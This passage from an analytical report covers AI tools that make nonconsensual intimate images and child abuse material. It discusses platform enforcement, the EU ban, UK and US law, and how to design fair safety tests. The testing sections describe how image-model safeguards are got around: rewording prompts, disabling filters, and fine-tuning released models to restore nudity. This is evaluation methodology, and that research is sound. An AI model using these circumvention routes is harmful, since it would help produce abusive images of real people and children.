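Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and some users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July 2025, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose. That is up to a tenth of those deleted, and people were still uploading more.

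The ban nevertheless made the models harder to get. Visitors to Civitai could no longer find them by browsing or run them on the site, and a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find the copies. Members of the archiving group could still get them easily. Nobody appears to have measured whether the number of abusive images fell.

Hugging Face could have removed many of the copies quickly. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, and the Zurich researchers had a list of the hashes of the deleted models. Hugging Face could have compared its own files with that list, much as hosts compare uploads with lists of known abuse images. An exact match would identify a copy even if it had been renamed.

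The company instead asked people to report violations. A week after 404 Media's article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed for making sexual images of female celebrities. When its journalists sent Hugging Face links to the models they had reviewed, the company removed some but left others, including a video model whose description referred to an actress's appearance at age 15. It also did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material. More recently, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found similarly uneven enforcement against models marketed for cyberattacks.

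### Can a platform judge consent?

A platform usually can't tell from a file whether the person it depicts agreed. A performer may sell a LoRA of herself, and a former partner may make one from the same pictures without her consent. Some models of public figures have legitimate uses. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media points out that people might use them for satire. Civitai's ban removed these along with the rest.

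Giving platforms more discretion also risks inconsistent enforcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes the company treating models of two political leaders differently. A vague rule about likeness makes such inconsistency more likely.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring uploaders to show evidence of consent before a platform hosts a model of an identifiable person, so the platform doesn't have to guess whether the person agreed. Civitai said it was working with others on standards for verifying consent, which might let it bring some of these models back. But performers may have to show identity documents to a site they don't trust. A platform could exempt plainly satirical models of politicians, but some people will use those models to make sexual images.

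Consent is irrelevant for sexual images of children, so the objection gives a platform no reason to leave those tools online. The objection is also weak for a photo editor that undresses whoever is in the uploaded picture, because the tool cannot verify that the person agreed. Blocking nude outputs that match an uploaded face would still let adults make erotic pictures of invented people. Bouchaud and Semenzin, who take no position against pornography or AI-generated sexual content as such, focus on real, identifiable people for this reason. The block would also stop adults from making nude edits of their own photographs, but they could use a service that verifies their identity.

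The objection is strongest for general-purpose models that can draw nudity but depict nobody in particular. The same file may serve an erotic illustrator and someone who wants to humiliate a colleague, and a site that only stores it can't tell them apart. Removing every such model would affect many lawful users. If the site also runs the model, it can leave the file available and block abusive requests.

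## What does the law now require of developers?

Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer an image generator in the European Union if it readily makes NCII or CSAM and lacks adequate safeguards. This rule clearly covers hosted services, but it may not cover a developer that publishes only a weights file, because the ban applies to AI *systems* and a weights file may not count as one. The main British and American laws deal mostly with tools made for abuse, the people who make or share the images, and the sites that display them.

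### What the European Union has banned

The European Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. It covers two kinds of AI system:

- **Systems that make NCII.** These produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The consent has to be for that particular use of AI, so a woman who once posed nude has not agreed to an AI edit of the photograph.
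- **Systems that make CSAM.** Consent is irrelevant here. The only exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police investigators and some safety testers.

The law's recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it but do not bind them, narrow the first ban. According to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban excludes cartoonish pictures, pictures of people who can't be identified, and partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered. A tool that only puts real women in underwear is therefore probably legal under this rule, and many of the Grok images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised may also fall outside it. People may also brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, as long as the edit exposes nothing more.

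### The test for a general-purpose tool

If a system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, nobody may offer it. For any other image generator, the ban applies only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse that people observe or report.

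The phrase about technical modification is in the binding article, so a court has to apply it. But the article does not define "significant".

The recitals call safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Their examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, filtering images, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A host can do all of these, but a developer that releases its weights can build only the first two into every copy.

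Neither the article nor the recitals specify an acceptable violation rate. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, about one in 200 prompts designed to produce sexual images succeeded. OpenAI could argue that this is a sufficient reduction, while a critic could point to the word "reliably" in the binding article.

A tool designed to make nude pictures of real people can still be legal if everyone depicted consents. Under the recitals, its provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox probably isn't enough, since it records only the uploader's claim that someone else consented.

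### Users and fines

The rule is narrower for deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator does not break the rule, even if the generator produces a nude by accident. Someone who gets around a good filter to make a fake nude can break it, even though the tool is legal.

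The ban probably does not extend to private individuals, although Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that it does. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and the amendment did not change that definition. A man at home who makes fake nudes of a colleague may therefore not be breaking the AI Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize creating and publishing such images.

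The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a small nudification company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000.

### Three cases

The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. As Alexandersson points out, the Act's open-source exemption does not cover Article 5's prohibitions, so an open-source licence does not make a forbidden system legal.

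| | Hosted generator with weak filters | Released model that complies with a plain request | Released model that complies only after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the provider? | The company that offers the service | Anyone who offers a working system built on it; the developer's position is disputed if it published only weights | Anyone who offers a working system built on the modified model |
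| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes with an interface, doubtful as bare weights | The same |
| Does an open-source licence exempt it? | No | No | No |
| Is it banned? | Very probably | Probably, if it counts as a system | Probably not for the original developer, but "significant" is undefined |

The answers about open-source licences are settled, as is the status of the hosted service. The rest of the table is interpretation.

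### A hosted generator with weak filters

A company that offers a photo editor is its provider even if the editor runs on somebody else's released model. If the editor undresses people when plainly asked to, the company will struggle to argue that its safeguards are state of the art, because ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. The recitals suggest that a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse.

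A service whose filters usually work is harder to judge. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites prompt blocking at OpenAI and Google as an example of a suitable safeguard, but adds that people can get around it. If the law required perfect prevention, the leading generators would all be illegal, so regulators will have to tolerate some failures. Hosts can't yet know how many.

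### A released model that complies with a plain request

A developer that publishes only a weights file could argue that it has not offered an AI system, even if the model undresses people as soon as someone loads it into an ordinary image program. This is its best defence against the ban, and it could make the same argument against the EU's marking duty. Alexandersson also considers it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights.

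This defence is plausible for a developer that publishes only weights, because the binding article is limited to systems. But there are reasons to doubt it. The new test refers to a system's training and architecture, which the model's developer decides. The recitals also mention open-source releases when they discuss how a provider should correct misuse, though this would still make sense if bare weights were exempt, because some developers release a complete program along with the weights.

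If the release does count as a system, the developer may point to a safety filter in the program, but Stable Diffusion's users could switch that filter off. Under the recitals, safeguards should account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and changing one setting can hardly be significant. The developer would therefore need protection in the weights as well as an optional filter.

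The developer must also respond to reported misuse, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. It could publish a safer version and stop offering the old one. The recitals probably don't require it to retrieve copies already on people's computers.

A developer who builds an app on the weights is in a much weaker legal position, because the app is plainly a system. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that at least two large nudification sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If the label is right, the sites' operators are the providers of those services. Alibaba's liability would depend on what it had released and how easily that version produced the forbidden images.

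### A released model that complies only after fine-tuning

A developer is safest if its model makes the forbidden images only after someone has trained it further. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is a technical modification in the ordinary sense of the words. Whether it is a significant one could depend on what a regulator measures:

- **The effect.** Training that teaches a model to undress people changes its behaviour greatly, so the modification is significant and the original developer is probably not responsible.
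- **The effort.** Someone can often adapt a model in less than an hour, and others can then load the finished LoRA in moments. On this view the modification may be minor, and the original developer would still need adequate safeguards against it.

In July 2025, the Commission issued guidance on a similar question elsewhere in the AI Act, namely when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties for the result. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, that happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the new duties cover only the modification. As a rough indicator of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

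A LoRA needs only a tiny fraction of that. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises the indicator because a modification can have a large effect while needing little computing power. Using the indicator for the new ban would also have an odd result, because almost no LoRA would count as a significant modification and the original developer might therefore be responsible for what its model does with one. But the guidance was not written for Article 5, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to use it there.

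Köver reads the law more favorably to the original developer. On this reading, if someone deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, the modified system counts as a new development for which that person is liable. This makes sense if the person then offers the modified system to others. But the new Article 5 does not exempt the original developer in such a case, and the recitals require providers to expect easy circumvention, so both the original developer and the person who modified the model could be responsible.

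The person who makes a LoRA for undressing people may escape the ban. A LoRA can't run without a model, so it is even less clearly a system than a full set of weights is. The AI Act's definition of placing a system on the market also covers only commercial activity, and a hobbyist who shares files for free could deny engaging in any. In October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the EU's new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. Anyone who combines the LoRA with a model and sells access to the result, however, commits the clearest violation, because they are offering a system intended for abuse.

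A broader ban could harm legitimate developers. According to Köver, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch warns that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. This is a strong argument against liability for anything a stranger might do with a model, but a much weaker one against a duty to prevent misuse that takes only a plain request, because developers can test for that before release.

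### Guidance and enforcement

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The final version may clarify what counts as "adequate" or "significant", but it won't bind the courts. The Commission said of its earlier guidelines on Article 5 that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. For now, developers risk the AI Act's largest fines if they fail to meet a standard that nobody has defined precisely.

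The Commission and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if the company that developed it, or another in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a small company's app built on a released model. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

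Some countries were not ready when the ban took effect. In a press release that day, Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), said the country had still not named a responsible authority. Ireland's AI Office, which will have to deal with many American companies with European headquarters there, was only five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Germany gave the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in the summer. Köver cites a report that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work.

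On that first morning, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites from Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main response to the law seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

Mantzarlis also describes a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The picture depicted nobody real, so the test did not produce NCII. Nothing suggests that these sites check whether the person in a picture is real, though in theory a site could have accepted this one because it recognised that the person was not. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test them with donated photographs.

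One day is too short to judge whether the ban works. Regulators usually have to investigate before they can fine anyone, and some operators hide who they are. The Commission started with companies it could identify, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

### The United Kingdom

British legislation on CSAM is more clearly aimed at model files. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, make, adapt or supply a tool made or adapted for producing CSAM. It defined such a tool to include information in electronic form, so a LoRA trained for this purpose would seem to qualify, whether or not it is an AI system or earns its maker any money.

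The definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. A developer that releases a general-purpose model with poor safeguards has not obviously made it for abuse, so the offence would mainly affect people who modify models. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools. Since February 2026 it has been a separate offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This offence applies to people acting at home, whom the EU's deployer rule may not cover.

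### The United States

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI-generated images. It does not require developers of image models to add safeguards. Someone who makes a fake nude but never publishes it or threatens to publish it does not commit a crime under the act.

Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The duty covers only images, so it does not require a model-sharing site to take down a LoRA. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK now has a 48-hour rule too, and criticise the EU for setting no fixed deadline. They add that such rules help only after the harm has happened, and often only if the person depicted finds and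 reports the image.

Government lawyers have used older laws against nudification sites. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Much of the suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which let the city act for the public without waiting for a victim to sue. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop.

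The city did not sue the developers of the models the sites used. Its case depended on what the operators had advertised and sold, so it did not have to show that any developer should have built a safer model. Closing the sites left the models available to anyone who wanted to open another site.

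## How can a safety claim be tested?

A fair test measures how often a model makes forbidden images for someone with the same access as a real user. With a hosted model, testers send requests to the whole service and repeat the test as the service changes. With a released model, they have to switch off the filter and train the model further, because any user can do both. For CSAM, the most direct test, trying to generate the images, is illegal.

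### Designing a fair test

Suppose a company says its photo editor "reliably refuses to undress people". Testers first need a version of this claim that a test result could contradict, such as "fewer than 1% of requests to undress an adult return a nude picture of that adult".

Testers decide in advance how much effort to spend on each request. They might allow one attempt, ten rewordings after a refusal, or an hour of further training. Each level of effort needs its own result, because an average over all of them would not describe any real user.

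The testers should write their requests before they see any results, because otherwise they could keep adding requests until something failed, or stop while everything still looked good. The developer should not see the exact requests, since it could train the model to refuse those and little else. Some requests should be harmless, like swapping a winter coat for a summer dress, because an editor that refused everything would pass the rest of the test.

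Every model in the comparison gets the same requests and makes the same number of pictures for each, because a request that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

People then judge the pictures in shuffled order, without knowing which model made them. They need a written rule for what counts as a violation. A rule that covers only nudity would miss some abuse. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have also used AI to remove women's hijabs from photographs.

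Software can label pictures faster and spares people from looking at them, but its mistakes can swamp the result. Alam and colleagues compared the automatic labels in their SPQR benchmark with the majority verdict of three people on 250 pictures. For nudity, the software wrongly flagged 12% of the safe pictures and missed 10% of the unsafe ones. Here is what those error rates would do to two invented models:

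| True violation rate | Unsafe pictures flagged | Safe pictures flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 10.8% | 19.8% |

One model is ten times worse than the other, but the software makes it look only about one and a half times worse. Testers can still use software to sort the pictures if people check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest.

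### What a clean result proves

If testers send 300 requests and get no forbidden images, the true violation rate could still be about 1%.

Let p be the chance that one request produces a forbidden image. If the requests are independent, the chance that n of them all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

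(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound because, at any higher rate, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures.

| Requests, all clean | 95% upper bound | Forbidden images in 100,000 similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
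| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The rule also depends on the requests being independent. If testers get 300 pictures by sending ten wordings thirty times each, and each wording always succeeds or always fails in the extreme case, the test is only as informative as ten requests. Up to about 26% of all possible wordings could still succeed. A clean result also provides no evidence about kinds of request that the testers left out.

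When a test finds violations, the developer should report the number of violations and a confidence interval for the rate. For example, 20 forbidden images in 1,000 independent requests is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%.

### Testing a hosted service

A hosted service may check both the user's prompt and the generated image, so testing the model alone would not show what a user can get from the service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that people can misuse hosted models from xAI, Google and OpenAI through a chatbot or an API. The same model may have different safeguards in each, so a result for ChatGPT doesn't automatically apply to an app that uses OpenAI's API.

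Ding and colleagues also cite *WIRED*'s finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Stan reported that both services refuse plain requests to undress someone. Both findings can be true because a service can refuse one wording and accept another, and only some rules treat a bikini as a violation.

Testers should use ordinary accounts, because suspensions are part of the protection. If the host closes an account after six requests, the testers should record the closure and how many forbidden images they got before it. A host may offer researchers an account that it won't suspend, which is useful for measuring the filters but makes the service look easier to abuse than it is. Testers can also report a forbidden image to the host and time the response.

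A result can go out of date within weeks. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted generator. Its share of the sexual results was only 0.58 times its share of the ordinary ones, far below the ratio for Wan 2.x. In late December, X gave its users Grok's photo-editing feature, and they were soon making up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The November search measured how people were using a video tool, not how safe it was. Nothing suggests that the search was wrong, but the new feature had changed what users could do.

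Testers should repeat the test on a schedule and whenever the host launches a new feature. If they send 300 requests a month to a service with a violation rate of 1%, they would expect about three forbidden images. If an update raised the rate to 5%, they would get about 15 and would almost certainly notice. A rise to 1.5% would produce four or five, which could easily be chance, so detecting small changes takes far more requests. Testers should also add new requests each time, in case the host has learned to block the old ones.

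### Testing a released model

Testers should run a released model without its safety filter, because a person who wants forbidden images will do the same. They can test the filter separately for companies that plan to use it. If a developer reports only the combined result, readers learn how the model behaves in a well-run app but not how it behaves when someone downloads it and removes the filter.

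Sending requests to an unchanged model is still not enough. As Kamachee and colleagues explain, this kind of test imitates the way people misuse a hosted model, but users of a released model can also modify it. There is little precedent for testing released models after harmful fine-tuning. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* also accepts that checks on the original model before release can't fully prevent misuse. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

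Testing therefore needs two further rounds. In the first, testers fine-tune the model on harmless pictures and measure the violation rate again. Such training can weaken a protection by accident, and Alam and colleagues call the person who does it an "unintentional attacker". Their examples include training a model on classical sculpture or beach photography after its developer has suppressed nudity. SPQR found that the effect varies with the protection and the training data, so testers need more than one harmless dataset.

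In the second round, the testers try to restore what the developer removed. They set a budget of pictures, computing time and money, and measure the violation rate at several points along the way. They should choose their own training settings, since Li and colleagues found that protections could fail against attacks the developer had not prepared for. They also check whether the model's output is still realistic, because training sometimes damages a model so badly that its pictures are useless to an abuser.

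Two invented models show why these rounds matter:

| | Violation rate as released | After harmless training | After an hour of hostile training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 6% | 60% |
| Model B | 2% | 2.5% | 12% |

A test that only sends requests would make Model A look four times safer than Model B. But someone who spent an hour on training would get forbidden images from Model A five times as often as from Model B. An illustrator who trained Model A on her own drawings would also end up with a model less safe than Model B, probably without knowing it.

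Testers need lawful material for hostile training. For nudity, they can use licensed pictures of adults who agreed to this use. For CSAM, they need a harmless stand-in.

### Auditing the Cinder test

Cinder's test of the five FLUX.2 models is one of the most detailed that any developer of released image models has published. Black Forest Labs chose Cinder, gave it instructions and published the results. It presumably also paid Cinder, but it doesn't disclose the terms or whether Cinder could have published bad results on its own. This arrangement is no reason to dismiss the findings, since a developer that wants an outside test has to pay somebody, but readers have only Black Forest Labs' summary of them.

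The test had several strengths. It used nearly 4,000 prompts, covering five kinds of written request and four kinds of request with uploaded pictures. People labelled the results, and for NCII they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable, which matches the harm better than nudity alone. They also noted how a model avoided making a forbidden image, for example by ignoring the request or cropping the picture. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, and ran the same evaluation on released models from other companies.

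The claim of "over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities" comes with a chart from Black Forest Labs in which each model's violation rate is a fraction of the rate for the worst model tested. If every model had failed half as often, the chart would look exactly the same. Two invented baselines show how far apart the true rates could be:

| Violation rate of rival models | FLUX.2 rate if ten times lower | Forbidden images in 1,000 requests to FLUX.2 |
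|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2 |

At 5%, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. At 0.2%, the chance would be about 18%.

The relative scale also hides how uncertain the comparison is. Black Forest Labs gives a total of about 3,800 prompts for the chart but does not make clear whether every model received all of them. If Cinder divided them equally among ten models, each would get 380. If one model then produced 2 forbidden images and another 20, the second would score ten times worse, but with counts that small, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from about 2 to 42. If the 380 prompts were also split equally between NCII and CSAM, and between written requests and uploaded pictures, each combination would have 95. Finding no violations in one combination would still be consistent with a true violation rate of about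 3%. If every model got all 3,800 prompts, the figures would be much more reliable.

Cinder also tested models on both written requests and uploaded pictures if they could handle both, but on only one kind if they could not. A model that failed on 2% of written requests and 20% of edits would have a failure rate of 11% in an evenly mixed test, but only 2% if it had no editing feature. Readers could not fairly compare the two rates, even though both would be correct.

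FLUX.2 may have had another advantage, because Black Forest Labs used Cinder's earlier findings to improve its models and the rival developers presumably never saw them. If the final round used similar prompts, FLUX.2 had in effect been prepared for them. Black Forest Labs could rule this out by stating that the final prompts were new. It also doesn't say whether the labellers knew which model had made each picture.

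The reported 77–98% reduction depends on which checkpoint (a version saved during development) the developer compares the finished models against. If that version failed on 40% of requests, the finished models would fail on 0.8–9.2%. If it failed on 4%, they would fail on less than 1%. The figure is good evidence that the safety training worked, but it doesn't measure how well the finished models are protected.

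The test's largest gap is that it omits fine-tuning. It provides no evidence for Black Forest Labs' forecast that its protections will be harder to remove than those of other models, or for its expectation that sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai will help by moderating harmful LoRAs. The omission matters because Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* describes that model as ideal for fine-tuning and LoRA training, and people downloaded the model more than 229,000 times in one month.

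Black Forest Labs doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. It also doesn't explain the legal arrangements for the CSAM part of the test, which anyone repeating the test would need to know.

Cinder's results are therefore fairly good evidence that the unmodified FLUX.2 models comply with abusive requests less often than the rivals it tested.

### Better than what?

Black Forest Labs had Cinder test other companies' models in order to assess the marginal risk of its own releases. In its simplest form:

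marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

There is a good argument for measuring risk this way. If people can already download an equally capable model that complies with half of all abusive requests, a new one that complies with 1% of them gives abusers very little. Withholding it would deprive illustrators and small companies of a useful tool while hardly protecting anyone.

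However, this measure rewards a developer for beating a bad baseline. Suppose the most popular released model fails on 50% of abusive requests. A new model that fails on 49% looks like an improvement and becomes the next baseline. After ten such releases, the newest model still fails on 40%, and abusers have ten more models to choose from. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was safer than the last. Kamachee and colleagues similarly warn that pointing to unsafe models already in circulation can become a pretext for a race to the bottom.

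The violation rate also measures only part of the harm a release could add. A new model that fails as often as an old one may still increase harm if its pictures are more realistic or it runs on cheaper hardware. Black Forest Labs helpfully lists a general quality score beside each model in its chart. The comparison should also cover fine-tuned versions, because abusers will choose whichever model is easiest to adapt.

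A developer can avoid much of this problem by also setting a fixed limit before testing. For example, it might decide not to release a model that fails on more than 1% of plain requests, whatever its competitors do. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer could not move it after seeing the results. The developer should also compare the model with the best-protected alternative, not only with the most popular ones.

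### Who may test for illegal images?

According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, making or possessing CSAM is a crime under British law even when AI produced it. Testers could therefore commit an offence if a model made such an image by accident, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies either cannot test for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII or face significant legal risk if they try. As a result, they can't properly check whether their safeguards work.

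In November 2025, the UK government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to authorise developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether someone built a tool to make prohibited material, or test whether a tool can make it. The defence can cover CSAM offences and the offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent.

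The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI plans to work with the Home Office and outside experts on the conditions, which should keep illegal images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations.

The power has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until ministers make the regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. That does not appear to have happened yet. Even with the regulations in place, the Act won't require a developer to have its model tested or to publish the result. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that when the government announced the plan, some campaigners argued that more was needed.

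The same Act creates the British offence of making or adapting a tool for producing CSAM, though the official text still lists it as not in force. The UK government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. But a hostile fine-tuning test for CSAM would involve that kind of optimisation. The offence has defences for crime investigators, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but none for an ordinary university laboratory. Researchers without authorisation would have to use stand-ins for CSAM, even if they never generated an image.

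The United States doesn't appear to have a comparable scheme, and US law forbids deliberately generating CSAM to test a safeguard, as Kale and colleagues explained. American courts do give some protection to images that depict no real child. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on certain wholly computer-generated images because it violated freedom of speech. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, describes a newer American ruling on AI images that he thinks British courts would not accept. This protection is little help to testers, because obscene images and images of an identifiable child can still be criminal in the United States, and testers can't be sure beforehand what a model will produce.

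### Tests that make nothing illegal

Most developers have had to rely on methods that AISI calls "indirect and imperfect". Several are available, and they answer different questions:

- Testers can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with a child wearing glasses. This tests the filtering method, but the real subject may be easier or harder to restore.
- They can check whether a model makes realistic nude pictures of adults. If it can't, it is much less likely to make sexual images of children. If it can, the test doesn't show whether it would combine the two.
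- A host can run abusive requests through its prompt check with the generator switched off. This shows how many requests would reach the model, but not what the model would do with them.
- A developer can compare its training data with lists of known CSAM. This won't find abuse images that nobody has listed.

A developer that reports such a test should name the stand-in. "We tested for child safety risks" could refer to any of these methods.

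Testing for NCII is easier because the offence depends on consent. Testers can use photographs of volunteers who have agreed to the test, or AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist. A leak would expose volunteers to the harm the test is meant to prevent, so testers should delete the results as soon as they have labelled them. AI-generated pictures avoid that risk, although a service might treat them differently from real photographs.

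The work can also harm the people who look at the images. Qiwei and colleagues argue that researchers should do it only with safeguards against secondary trauma and with experts in preventing sexual violence as partners from the design stage. Few technical researchers seem to have much experience in this area. Of the 39 highly cited papers on deepfake defences that Qiwei and colleagues examined, 34 never mentioned NCII and none proposed a defence designed specifically for it.

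### Terms that forbid testing

A lawful test may still break a contract. The FLUX licence forbids users from circumventing usage restrictions, and hosted services often have similar terms. A researcher who finds a weakness might lose their account halfway through the test or get a letter from the company's lawyers after publishing. If they ask permission first, they may have to let the company decide what they publish.

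BILETA (2026), an association of British and Irish technology lawyers, has proposed "safe harbours" for researchers who look for failures in high-risk models. A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't be punished. A developer could promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts, but it can't protect them from prosecution. Researchers whose tests might produce illegal images would still need a law like the British one.

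Abusers might pose as researchers to exploit such a promise. A developer could reduce that risk by requiring researchers to register their plans, get approval from an ethics board and report any weakness privately before publishing. These rules would exclude some capable amateurs, but they would also give the developer of a hosted service time to fix the weakness.

### A checklist for reading a developer's claim

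| Question | What a convincing answer contains |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | An outside group that was free to publish bad results |
| What exactly did they test? | For a hosted model, the app and the API through ordinary accounts; for a released model, the weights without the filter |
| How many requests did they send? | A number for each model and each harm, with harmless requests included |
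| Who judged the pictures? | People with a written rule who did not know which model made each picture |
| How often did the model fail? | An absolute figure, such as 7 in 1,000, and not only "ten times fewer" |
| How certain is that figure? | A range, or an upper bound of about 3 divided by the number of requests if nothing failed |
| What was the comparison? | Other models that faced the same requests, including a well-protected one |
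| Did the testers keep trying? | The chance of success after many attempts as well as after one |
| Did they train the model further? | Violation rates after harmless and hostile training, with the time and data used |
| How did they test for CSAM? | The name of the lawful stand-in, or the legal authority for a direct test |
| When did they test? | A date, the model version and a plan to test again after changes |
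| What result would have stopped the release? | A limit that the developer set before the test |
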